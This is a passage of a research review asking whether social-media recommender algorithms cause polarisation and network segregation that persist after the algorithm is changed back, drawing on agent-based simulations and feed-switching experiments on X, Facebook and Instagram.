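In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen simulated a feed that first changes which posts users see and then changes whom they follow. X's code predicts new follows, which suggests that a real feed can do the same. Each of the 500 simulated users follows about 15 others and also sees ten recommended posts per round. Opinions range from −1 to 1, and users move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion and ignore the rest. Occasionally, they unfollow someone whose post fell outside that range and follow someone whose recommended post fell within it.

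The recommender chooses posts at random, by closeness of opinion, or by the number of contacts that the author and the user share. Zhao and colleagues call the last two content-based and link-based recommendation. Content-based recommendation can make the network segregate before opinions polarise, while link-based recommendation more often lets opinions polarise first.

If people change their minds quickly, two opinion clusters form before many users have unfollowed anyone, but if they change their minds slowly, unfollowing segregates the network first. In the slower case, content-based recommendation made users unfollow people about a third earlier, but the outcome also depended on reposting. Nearly all the networks that segregated first still ended in consensus without reposts, but with reposts many ended in lasting polarisation because some users got stuck in separate clusters before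 opinions could converge.

Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of recommendation rather than different strengths, so they did not look for a tipping point in the recommender's strength. However, they calculated how an average user's opinion would move in a population with one central cluster and in one with two opposed clusters. It would move towards the centre in the first and towards the nearer cluster in the second, so both states are self-sustaining. These movements were almost the same under all three kinds of recommendation.

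In this model, two tight camps more than 0.45 apart ignore each other's posts. Their division is an absorbing state, so no change of recommender can bring them together, even one that chooses posts at random. Zhao and colleagues propose switching from content-based to link-based recommendation as a network divides, and suggest that this could open up established echo chambers, but they did not simulate the switch. Under their rules, it could change opinions only while some users still find posts from the other side acceptable.

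### Collaborative filtering without ties

A recommender can also divide users who have no ties. Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization*, simulated users who repeatedly click on one of many items, which could be songs or opinions. The recommender uses everyone's past clicks, weighting each user by their similarity to the person choosing, raised to the power α, and each item by how often that user has clicked on it, raised to the power β. A higher α gives similar users more influence, and a higher β favours items already popular with them. The standard algorithm sets both to 1.

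The model has three phases. When β is below 1, users click on every item equally often. When β is above 1, each user settles on a single item. In that case, all users settle on the same item if α is below 1, but they can split into groups with different items if α is above 1.

An example with two items shows why α has a threshold. Suppose 40 users click on item A 99% of the time, 60 users click on item B 99% of the time, and β is very large. The similarity between users from different groups is about 0.02. At α = 2, each member of the other group has a weight of 0.02², or 0.0004. A user from the smaller group then clicks on A with probability 40/(40 + 60 × 0.0004), or 99.9%, so their preference for A gets stronger. At α = 0.5, the weight is about 0.14 and the probability falls to 82%, so the smaller group's preference for A weakens.

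Consensus is stable at every α, because users who all click on the same item remain similar to each other. Above α = 1, consensus and polarisation are therefore both stable at the same α, but a large population that starts with no preferences will almost never reach consensus. If α is very large, the probability that five users choosing among ten items all settle on the same one is 1 in 10,000, and it falls tenfold with each additional user.

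Having two stable states does not help to explain persistence in this model, because in a large population groups form as soon as α exceeds 1 and dissolve when it drops below 1. Groups would therefore survive a return to the old setting only if that setting would also divide a new population. Bellina and colleagues kept α and β fixed in each run, so this too is inferred from their equations.

The record of past clicks can still make recovery very slow. In the model, each new click counts for less as the record grows. If a user's first 1,000 clicks were all on one item and the platform then recommended items at random, that item's share of the record would take about another 1,000 clicks to fall to half. Someone who observed only the first hundred clicks after the change might conclude that reverting had failed, although the user was steadily recovering.

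Other users' ratings can also keep a person's recommendations narrow. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) simulated recommendations for users in a set of MovieLens film ratings. Long exposure narrowed the range of films that users received, and a user could not easily widen it again by changing only their own ratings. But this result concerns one user acting alone, while a company that reverts its recommender does so for everyone at once.

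## Simulations that turn the recommender off or back

Researchers have changed a simulated recommender for everyone partway through a run in at least two studies, with different results. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) switched off a link recommender that had segregated a network, and the segregation faded. In *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015) reversed a recommender that had concentrated viewers on a few popular films, and part of the concentration remained. Neither simulation lets opinions change, so it is still unclear whether polarised opinions would persist after the recommender was changed.

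### A network and its unexposed twin

Zhang and colleagues' simulation begins with two groups of 50 users. Two numbers describe each user's interests, and users in the same group have similar numbers. Five newcomers join at every step. Each newcomer looks at 100 random users and is more likely to form ties with similar ones, then looks at 100 friends of friends and forms ties with about 5% of them. At the start, about 60% of each group's ties are internal, compared with the 50% expected if users ignored groups.

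For a set period, every user also gets one recommendation per step and accepts it half the time. Zhang and colleagues tested two recommenders. The first favours users with similar interests so strongly that it is about 22,000 times as likely to suggest a typical member of the user's own group as a typical member of the other group. The second picks friends of friends at random. When the recommendations start at step 50, the network has about 350 users, so recommendations add about 175 ties per step, while the five newcomers add about 25 through friends of friends.

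For every run, Zhang and colleagues also simulated the same network without recommendations, and they measured the recommender's effect as the difference between the two. The similarity recommender raised clustering (how often two contacts of the same user are also tied to each other) above the level in the unexposed network. But clustering was falling anyway as the network grew, so comparing the network before and after would have misleadingly shown a decrease. Real platforms have no unexposed copy to compare with, and A/B tests are an imperfect substitute because users in the two groups affect each other.

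The similarity recommender raised both clustering and network segregation while it was on. Zhang and colleagues call this segregation homophily and measure it by the excess of ties within groups. After the switch-off, clustering and segregation drifted back towards the path they would have followed without the recommender. The friend-of-friend recommender lowered both, and these effects faded too. It mixed the groups because it ignored interests, whereas friend-of-friend suggestions in the model of Veider and colleagues also had to match the user's opinion.

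If two networks with different histories converge at the same setting in the up-and-down test, that is a sign of slow recovery rather than hysteresis. Recovery here is slow because it depends mostly on newcomers. Users keep their recommended ties after the switch-off, so segregation falls only as new ties dilute the old ones or as users leave. Suppose a network has 10,000 ties when the recommender stops, 80% of them internal, and 60% of newcomers' ties are internal. After another 10,000 ties, the overall share is 70%, and it takes 20,000 more to reach 65%. On a platform that had stopped growing, segregation might hardly fall unless people dropped old ties.

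One effect, inequality in the number of ties per user, grew much larger after the switch-off, even under the friend-of-friend recommender, which had reduced it while running. Users present during the recommendations kept their many extra ties, while newcomers never got these extra ties. As more newcomers joined, the well-connected users became a smaller minority. This effect also fades in a variant where each accepted recommendation replaces an old tie. The growing inequality is therefore a gap between older and newer users, and it can widen while the two groups are mixing again.

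### Mediated ties

Some ties that people form on their own would not exist without an earlier recommendation. Suppose a platform suggests Ben to Ana, and they form a tie. Farah later joins, befriends Ben and meets Ana through him. The platform never suggested Ana to Farah, but Farah could not have met Ana this way without Ana and Ben's tie. Zhang and colleagues call such ties mediated.

The recommender's bias persists through mediated ties after the recommender is switched off. In the simulations, about a third of the ordinary ties that newcomers formed through friends of friends crossed between the groups. The share of mediated ties that crossed was lower after the similarity recommender and higher after the friend-of-friend recommender. The proportion of newcomers' ties that were mediated increased with how long the recommender had run, and it did not fall after the switch-off.

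To find out how much these ties matter, Zhang and colleagues reran the simulations but let newcomers reach friends of friends only through ties that had formed without a recommendation. The recommended ties remained but could not lead to new ones. Segregation returned to the unexposed path faster, and the gap between the two versions accounted for a growing share of the remaining effect over time.

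In the example with 10,000 ties, mediated ties might raise the internal share among newcomers' ties from 60% to 64%. The overall share would then be 72% instead of 70% after the first 10,000 new ties, and 68% instead of 65% after 30,000. Full recovery would require the mediated ties to lose their bias too, which should happen gradually because every newcomer also meets random strangers. A platform could speed this up by leaving recommended ties out when it counts mutual friends, although users would still introduce their friends to each other.

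Mediated ties are a good reason to expect segregation to outlast a recommender for a while. But in this feedback, ties affect other ties, and opinions play no part. Even if this feedback made segregation permanent, it would not meet the condition that the loop between ties and opinions keeps both states stable.

### Why fixed opinions matter

Every user in these simulations keeps the same interests, and newcomers' interests come from the same distribution before, during and after the recommendations. When the recommender stops, users therefore choose ties exactly as they would have if it had never existed, which makes recovery much easier.

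If contacts influenced each other, the recommender could change which ties people prefer. The model measures similarity by multiplying the matching numbers in two users' pairs and adding the products. Two moderate groups might be at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which gives a similarity of 1 within a group and 0.96 across groups, so strangers from different groups get on almost as well as strangers from the same one. If years of like-minded contacts then moved the groups to (0, 1) and (1, 0), similarity would still be 1 within a group but would fall to 0 across groups. Users would go on forming few ties across groups after the recommender was turned off, and those ties might influence them too weakly to bring the groups back together.

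Whether this would produce hysteresis depends on how strongly people influence each other and how many newcomers arrive with moderate views. Zhang and colleagues list changing interests as future work and suggest biased assimilation, which Dandekar and colleagues studied, as one way to model them.

### When unpopular films disappear

Zeng and colleagues found hysteresis in a network that links users to films. They took ratings from MovieLens (943 users and 1,682 films) and Netflix (1,014 users and 2,049 films), and linked a user to a film if the user had rated it at least 3 out of 5. At each step of the simulation, every user drops their oldest link and picks a new film from a list of 20 recommendations, usually one near the top.

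The recommender is a collaborative filter that scores a film by its similarity to those the user already has. The similarity of two films is

(number of users they share)/(product of their audiences)^θ

Raising the parameter θ makes the filter favour popular films less. Suppose a user has seen a film with an audience of 100. A popular film with an audience of 400 shares 60 of those viewers, and a niche film with an audience of 10 shares 5. At θ = 0 the popular film scores 60 and the niche film scores 5. At θ = 1 the scores are 0.0015 and 0.005, so the filter ranks the niche film higher.

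Zeng and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all films are equally popular and close to 1 when a single film has the whole audience. Starting from the real data, the simulations settled at very different levels:

| Data | Favouring niche films (θ = 1) | Before the simulation | Favouring popular films (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
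| Netflix | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

In the simulations, a network that had become fairly equal at θ = 1 went all the way to high inequality when θ changed to 0. But when a network had become unequal at θ = 0, changing θ to 1 only partly restored equality.

The reason is that a film without viewers shares no users with any other film, so its score is zero whatever θ is, and the filter cannot recommend it. When the filter favours popular films, many niche films lose all their viewers, and switching to the setting that favours niche films can then help only those that still have some. Another result from Zeng and colleagues supports this explanation. When they removed many of the links at random before starting the simulation, even the setting that favours niche films led to high inequality, because films with only a few viewers soon lost them all.

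If users follow only recommendations, a film that has lost its audience cannot regain it. This is an absorbing state, much like the separated camps in the adaptive voter model. Zeng and colleagues also found hysteresis when users sometimes chose films independently. Lost films can then regain viewers, so an absorbing state alone cannot explain the hysteresis, although a film that regains one or two viewers may soon lose them again.

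This hysteresis is in the popularity of films, which does not measure polarisation. Two films with 500 viewers each are equally popular whether they split the population into two separate groups of fans or attract a random mixture of people. Extreme inequality in popularity may even mean that everybody watches the same few films, which is closer to consensus. The model also has no ties between users and no opinions that could influence anyone.

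A similar mechanism could matter for polarisation if the items were accounts that people in both camps follow. If such accounts lost nearly all their followers under a partisan recommender, a collaborative filter might be unable to make them popular again after the company reverted the change. The company would then have to promote them another way, such as by showing them to random users for a while. Nobody seems to have tested this.

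Preventing the loss may require a smaller sacrifice than repairing it. In the simulations, keeping inequality at its original level would have lowered the recommender's accuracy to 17% below its best on the MovieLens data and 12% below its best on the Netflix data.

### One user against the system

Noordeh and colleagues found that a single user could not easily widen their own recommendations. They measured diversity as the average distance between recommended films, based on descriptive tags such as "futuristic" or "humorous". Diversity fell about 7% within ten rounds, from 6.75 to 6.30.

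Noordeh and colleagues then tried several ways for one user to reverse the decline in diversity. Two used optimisation software to search for ratings that would produce more varied recommendations. Others gave high ratings to films as different as possible from those the user had seen, or to films chosen at random. None of these increased diversity significantly. This doesn't prove that escape is impossible, because they describe the search for such ratings as difficult. Their simulated users also watch everything the system recommends and give exactly the ratings it predicts, so the new ratings always confirm its predictions.

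Even so, the result suggests that recovery should not be left to individuals, for example by letting them reset their own feeds, because everyone else's data would still shape what they see.

### Partisan networks among language-model agents

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform where reverting would fail simply because the network segregates under either feed. Each of the 500 users is a language model playing a person based on a respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users post about the news, repost and follow each other.

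Larooij and Törnberg measured segregation with the E–I index, which subtracts the share of ties within groups from the share between groups. The average was −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a political group. They describe this as segregation without a recommendation algorithm, but half of each timeline in these runs consisted of popular posts from accounts the user did not follow. A separate set of runs, in which the newest posts replaced the popular ones, gives better evidence. Attention became much more equal, with the most-followed user averaging 56 followers instead of 203, but segregation did not fall.

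Each run used a single feed throughout, so no network was switched from one feed to another. If real users behaved like these agents, however, they would remain segregated after a return to a chronological feed, even without hysteresis.

The main doubt is whether real users behave like this. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) asked language models to choose friends for 50 invented Americans. With the two more realistic prompting methods, cross-party ties were 66% and 82% rarer than expected by chance, compared with 47% rarer in Twitter data. Of the reasons the models gave for their choices, 87% mentioned politics. GPT-4o formed no cross-party ties.

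Larooij and Törnberg used GPT-4o-mini for their main runs. If their political groups had been two parties of equal size, an index of −0.84 would mean that ties between the parties were 84% rarer than chance. That is much closer to the language models' exaggerated figure than to Twitter's. The bias also affects their comparison of feeds, because an agent that chooses whom to follow mainly by party will end up in a partisan network whatever it sees. The simulation could therefore miss an effect that the feed has on people.

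Small details of the set-up can also change the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) presented the description of a strategic player as a bullet list instead of a paragraph, and cooperation in a repeated game fell by 76 percentage points. With another language model, the same change made a difference of only about one point. They also simulated 100 agents with fixed opinions and fixed ties discussing AI regulation. A slightly more segregated starting network raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 46% to 54%. Ye and colleagues regard this as a plausible effect of the network, not a flaw in the simulation. But because the ties and opinions were fixed, this dependence on the starting network is not evidence of hysteresis.

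Most studies that checked have also found less varied behaviour among language-model agents than in human populations, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). This could matter a great deal when the recommender is changed back, because in models such as the adaptive voter model a few unusual people with friends in both camps can reunite a divided network. Larooij and Törnberg's own review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), finds that researchers have not done enough to validate such simulations, and warns that language models may make the problem worse.

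Some evidence supports these agents. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, added news posts to the feeds of thousands of agents, which then engaged more with news, as people had in a comparable experiment. But this test covered immediate reactions to posts, and agents that react realistically to headlines may still be poor predictors of which friendships last.

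### The sweep that is still missing

As of December 2026, no published simulation appears to have raised and then lowered the strength of a similarity-based recommender while letting both opinions and ties change. The model of Franco and colleagues has all the parts needed to do this, but they started a new population for every setting.

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, found bistability in a model where everyone receives the same recommendation and its influence depends on how well it fits each person's existing beliefs. People close to the recommended position would be drawn to it while those far away would barely react, which may be why the same recommendation can lead to two outcomes. But this bistability is in opinions, and the result does not show that feedback between opinions and ties would also produce bistability.

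Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, switched their recommender on but never off. Clustering ended up about 10% lower when they switched it on at step 40 instead of step 10, mostly because ties that had already formed between communities survived. But all their main runs ended at step 50, before the network had settled, so the difference might have disappeared later.

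A full sweep of Franco and colleagues' model would not be difficult. It could raise the strength of opinion matching, β, gradually from 0.5 to 2 and then lower it back to 0.5, which would test the earlier estimate that camps formed at 2 survive at 0.5. Opinions in the model take hundreds of rounds to settle, and the longest published runs lasted 3,000, so each step of the sweep would need a similar number of rounds.

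The sweep would also need two sets of comparison runs, one that stayed at 0.5 throughout and one that stayed at 2 after the rise. The second set is needed because polarisation can fade even when the recommender doesn't change. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, most of the populations that ended in consensus had temporarily polarised first.

Researchers would also have to decide what switching the recommender off means. In Franco and colleagues' model, all new ties come from recommendations. If recommendations stopped, two disconnected camps would stay apart forever because nobody could form a tie between them, whereas the camps would merge if random suggestions replaced the recommendations. Adding the organic ties from Zhang and colleagues' model would avoid this artificial choice.

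## The experiment that switched X's feed on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested a real recommender on real people, rather than a simulated one on users whose behaviour a researcher had programmed. They moved some X users to the algorithmic feed and others away from it. Only the move to the algorithmic feed shifted opinions. Hysteresis could produce this asymmetry, but so could users following accounts quickly and unfollowing them slowly, or a difference between the people in the two groups.

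### Two experiments in one

X users could already choose between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without the company's help by paying people to stay on one of them. They recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the experiment, which lasted about seven weeks that summer. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% were using the chronological one.

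Gauthier and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant to the chronological or algorithmic feed, regardless of which they had used before. This created two experiments, one with the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed and one with the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed. Each experiment compared people assigned to switch feeds with people assigned to keep the one they had. About 85% of participants said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

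### Opinions moved in one direction

Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They were also 3.7 points more likely to follow any conservative account. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no significant difference to any of these. The rounded averages for the four groups show the asymmetry:

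| Outcome (%) | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

A survey with many questions will produce some differences by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on made the index 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. The estimated effect of switching it off was a rise of 0.02, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.03. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the fall would have been close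 to 0.12, so a small sample is unlikely to explain why none appeared.

Philine Widmer, one of the experimenters, said the team had expected some effect on attitudes, but not one so clearly in one direction (Dolan, 2026, *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*). Widmer describes the effects as small by the usual conventions, though they appeared after only seven weeks and many people have used such feeds for years.

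### A shift to the right, not necessarily apart

Switching the feed on or off did not change affective polarisation or partisanship. On a measure that combines the two, switching on had an effect of −0.004 standard deviations and switching off had an effect of 0.002. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the experimenters works, suggests that opinions on current issues are easier to change than political identities, which may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

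The results for opinion polarisation are less clear. The main results describe average opinions, not how widely opinions were spread, and if everyone shifts equally to the right, the distance between the two sides stays the same. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, which would have left the two sides further apart. But Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences between groups reliably.

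The new follows don't establish network segregation either, because following a conservative activist adds a tie within the camp for a Republican but across camps for a Democrat. The experiment therefore showed that a recommender changed opinions and ties, but did not show that it raised polarisation, the first of the four conditions.

### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts than the chronological feed. It also contained 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

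A later audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), found a similar tilt using 1,120 X accounts that a language model operated in the weeks after the American election of November 2024. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in For You than in Following, while the frequency of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly. The audit supports the experiment's finding about content but could not test its finding about attitudes, because each account followed a fixed description of a person and had no opinions that could shift. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to the experiment, a reanalysis of its data or a replication of its effect on attitudes.

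People who switched to the algorithm followed a larger number of conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, but not a larger number of liberal activists or news outlets. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the experimenters, points out in T-invariant's *Social Networks* (2026) that the algorithm also favoured posts by left-wing activists, yet this did not lead users to follow them. When people switched the algorithm off, their follow lists stayed much like those of people who kept it on.

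The best evidence for this explanation comes from the chronological feeds of people who were using the algorithm instead. The extension saved both feeds whichever one a participant had been assigned, so Gauthier and colleagues could see what people on the algorithm would have found in the chronological feed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts in that feed from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for those who switched to the algorithm than for those who stayed (margin of error 2.6 to 15.5 points), an increase of 60%. No such difference existed before the experiment. Since a chronological feed shows only followed accounts, the increase must come from a change in whom people followed.

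A few new follows can change a chronological feed a lot, because accounts that post more often take up more of it. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, then adds five activists who each post ten times a day. The activists make up less than 5% of the accounts followed but supply a third of the posts.

The result supports the earlier point that a chronological feed can preserve the effects of the algorithm it replaces. But the estimate is imprecise, because only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If they resembled the full sample, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed.

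In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, takes a similar view of the mechanism, attributing the effects to engagement and amplification rather than direct ideological persuasion. On this account, users change whom they follow, which prolongs their exposure, so removing the new follows might undo the change in opinion. An experiment could test this by asking a random half of the people who had switched the algorithmic feed on to go back to their old follow lists. If only that half's opinions recovered, the new follows were sustaining the change, and if neither half's did, the change was persisting without them.

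Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions and follow lists at about the same time, after the seven weeks, so their results cannot establish which changed first. Activists may have changed their followers' opinions, or people whose opinions had already shifted may have sought out activists. A feedback loop between ties and opinions would need both effects, which the experiment did not separate.

### Nobody switched on and then off

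No participant in the study went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. The people who switched to the algorithm were still using it at the end, and the people who switched off it had already been using it when the experiment began. Some accounts nevertheless describe people returning to their old feed. The Queensland University of Technology (QUT) reports that the new following patterns "endured even after switching back to the chronological feed". T-invariant similarly describes users switching back, and calls the shift in their views irreversible.

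The asymmetry is therefore a difference between two groups who had chosen different feeds. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older than those who started on the algorithmic feed, and more often white and university graduates. They also used X more often, and more of them used it for hard news (73% compared with 68%).

Gauthier and colleagues checked whether these differences could explain the result. They reweighted the participants so that the chronological group matched the algorithmic group on them, and then did the reverse. The asymmetry remained both times. They also used the same kind of information to predict which feed each person would have chosen. People's response to a switch depended on the feed they had actually been using, not the predicted one. Finally, they calculated how much the participants who dropped out could have distorted the estimates, and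 concluded that dropouts did not explain the results.

These checks cover only characteristics the survey recorded. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently when the content changes. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, makes the same point in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions. Laspra describes the persistence of the effect as a hypothesis and as probably the study's most significant contribution.

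In the missing experiment, researchers would switch users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, then switch a random half of them back and keep measuring both halves alongside a group that had never switched. Comparing the users who switched back with those who never switched would show whether the first group's opinions and follows recovered.

### The same asymmetry with one resting state

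Even if the same people had switched on and then off, a lasting follow list could produce the asymmetry without bistability. Let y be the number of accounts a user follows because the algorithm showed them, and K the number of such accounts they would ever want to follow. Then

dy/dt = s × a × (K − y) − d × y

Here s is 1 when the algorithm is on and 0 when it is off, a is the rate at which the user finds and follows the remaining accounts, and d is the rate at which they unfollow. With invented values of K = 10, a = 0.2 per week and d = 0.005 per week, a user who starts with none of these accounts and switches the algorithm on follows about 7.4 of them after seven weeks. A long-term user of the algorithm follows about 9.8, and still follows about 9.4 seven weeks after switching it off.

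Switching the algorithm on therefore adds seven accounts, while switching it off removes less than half of one. But the equation has only one resting state for each setting. With the algorithm off, y always falls towards zero, though it takes more than two and a half years to halve, which counts as slow recovery under the up-and-down test.

The asymmetry requires users to follow most of the accounts that appeal to them quite soon, and then to keep them. Slow unfollowing alone would not produce it. If the algorithm kept supplying new accounts at a constant rate, a long-term user's list would stop growing only when unfollows matched new follows. Switching the algorithm off would stop the new follows while the unfollows continued, so in seven weeks the list would shrink by as much as a new user's list grows when the algorithm is switched on.

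The averages in the experiment fit this description. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm were about as likely to hold anti-Zelensky views (40.9%) as people who had stayed on it (41.0%), and the two groups were also close on Republican priorities. If the effect had still been growing steadily, long-term users should have been higher on both measures. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so the match could be a coincidence.

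The effect of switching the algorithm on is harder to explain. Twitter introduced the algorithm in 2016 and it was the default, so many of the people on the chronological feed had presumably used it before. If follows lasted for years, these people should already have been following the accounts it promoted. They may have unfollowed those accounts since, or the algorithm may have been promoting different ones by 2023, after Elon Musk bought the platform. They may also have switched the algorithm off early because they disliked it. Some of these explanations imply that the algorithm's effects wear off, which would be evidence against both permanent follow lists and hysteresis.

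Seven weeks is too short to show how long the effect lasts. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that nobody knows whether it persists, grows or fades in the long term. Zhuravskaya described a "ratchet effect" in the interview with T-invariant but also said that the experiment cannot establish its duration. A ratchet differs somewhat from hysteresis because it turns only one way and has no lower tipping point.

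### One user's feed and everyone's

Switching one person's feed also leaves the rest of the network as it was. Laspra cites an estimate that 21% of American adults, or about 55 million people, use X, which works out to one participant for every 11,000 users. The participants were scattered among people who kept their existing feeds, so the control parameter of the network as a whole did not change.

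In the models with two stable states, people stay in their camps because their contacts do. Someone who switches off the algorithmic feed while their contacts keep it on still sees what those contacts post and repost. If contacts keep people's opinions from changing, one person who switches alone might not change their opinions, even if switching everyone's feed at once would restore a mixed network. Finding no effect from switching off is compatible with a network that has one stable state or two.

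Hysteresis could still occur within a single user's account. Someone who follows conservative activists may become more conservative and then follow more of them, while an otherwise identical user who never starts following them does neither. Both patterns could be stable on the same chronological feed. The experiment is better suited to detecting this kind of hysteresis than the network-wide kind, but researchers would first have to rule out that users are just slow to unfollow accounts.

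*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, October 2026) simulates switching every user's feed at once. It models which posts by Italian politicians and news outlets Twitter users saw, and which of these they retweeted. The paper fits the model to each month of data from 2018 to 2022, except Januaries. In the fitted version, users mostly see accounts that they and similar users retweeted the month before. In the chronological version, they see only accounts they retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts post.

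Pisani and colleagues measured segregation by modularity, which is higher when politicians and outlets form clusters whose members share many users with each other and few with accounts in other clusters. Giving everyone the chronological feed lowered modularity in every simulation, by 0.11 on average. When only a randomly chosen 10% of users received it, modularity still fell in 86% of simulations. Individual-level experiments cannot detect this change, because the overlap between audiences is a property of the whole network.

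If the model is right, at least one kind of segregation would start to fall soon after the whole platform returned to a chronological feed, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no effect from switching the algorithmic feed off for individual users. Pisani and colleagues obtained this fall without any new ties. Users spread their attention more evenly across accounts they already retweeted, instead of concentrating it on those favoured by similar users.

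But the simulation covers only one month after each switch and restarts from real data every month, so it cannot show whether the lower segregation would last or whether users would gradually sort themselves into camps again. Simulated users can stop retweeting an account but never start retweeting a new one, which leaves out the new follows that Gauthier and colleagues consider responsible for the persistence. The simulation also does not model opinions. It tracks real changes in segregation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61 between simulated and observed months, and Pisani and colleagues caution against taking the simulated levels as forecasts for the real debate.

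## Other experiments on feeds and ties

If the effects of X's algorithm persist because people keep the accounts they followed while using it, then experiments that change whom people follow should have lasting effects. Changing only what people see should either do nothing or have effects that wear off once the old feed returns. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, mostly in the United States, and the results only partly fit these predictions.

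### Changing what people see

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed instead of the default algorithmic one for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. The chronological feed made users spend much less time on the platform and see more political and untrustworthy content, but it did not measurably change their polarisation or political attitudes.

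The Meta experiment switched people from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues later found that the same switch had no effect on X. Nobody in the Meta experiment switched the other way, so the result doesn't show whether Facebook's algorithm had polarised people when they first started using it.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, by Nyhan and colleagues, reports an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users from September to December 2020. For a random half of them, Facebook demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Such posts made up 36% of what this group saw (about 92 posts a day), compared with 54% in the control group (about 143 a day). None of eight measures of attitudes changed, including affective polarisation and the extremity of people's views. Most of the estimated effects were within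 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

The surveys took place while the demotion was still in force, so they could not have detected any fading. Nyhan and colleagues also warn that showing people less like-minded content might not reduce polarisation as much as showing them more would increase it. For ethical reasons, they tested only the effect of showing less. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* describes another experiment from the same project, in which some Facebook users saw no reshared posts. This had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions either.

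Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site that resembled YouTube and altered its recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, some could choose from a balanced set of videos and others from a slanted one. The effects on policy attitudes were limited, but the exposure was brief.

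Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found that changing people's exposure to hostile political posts changed their feelings towards the other party. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds for a week. A language model picked out posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for partisan violence. People who saw fewer of these posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more of them were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Each effect is about as large as three years of change in American partisan feeling.

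The two effects are similar in size, although exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in one group and rose by only 23% in the other. Adding a hostile post may therefore have more effect than removing one, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The added posts also came from other participants' feeds, so they may have differed from what people normally saw. Even a real difference between adding and removing posts would not be hysteresis, because the two groups ended up at different levels of exposure and nobody returned to their starting level.

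Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the week ended, so their study does not show whether the effect lasted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the final survey found no significant difference, which may mean that the effect on emotions faded. However, the two measures are not directly comparable, because the final survey asked about the whole previous week and not about the present moment.

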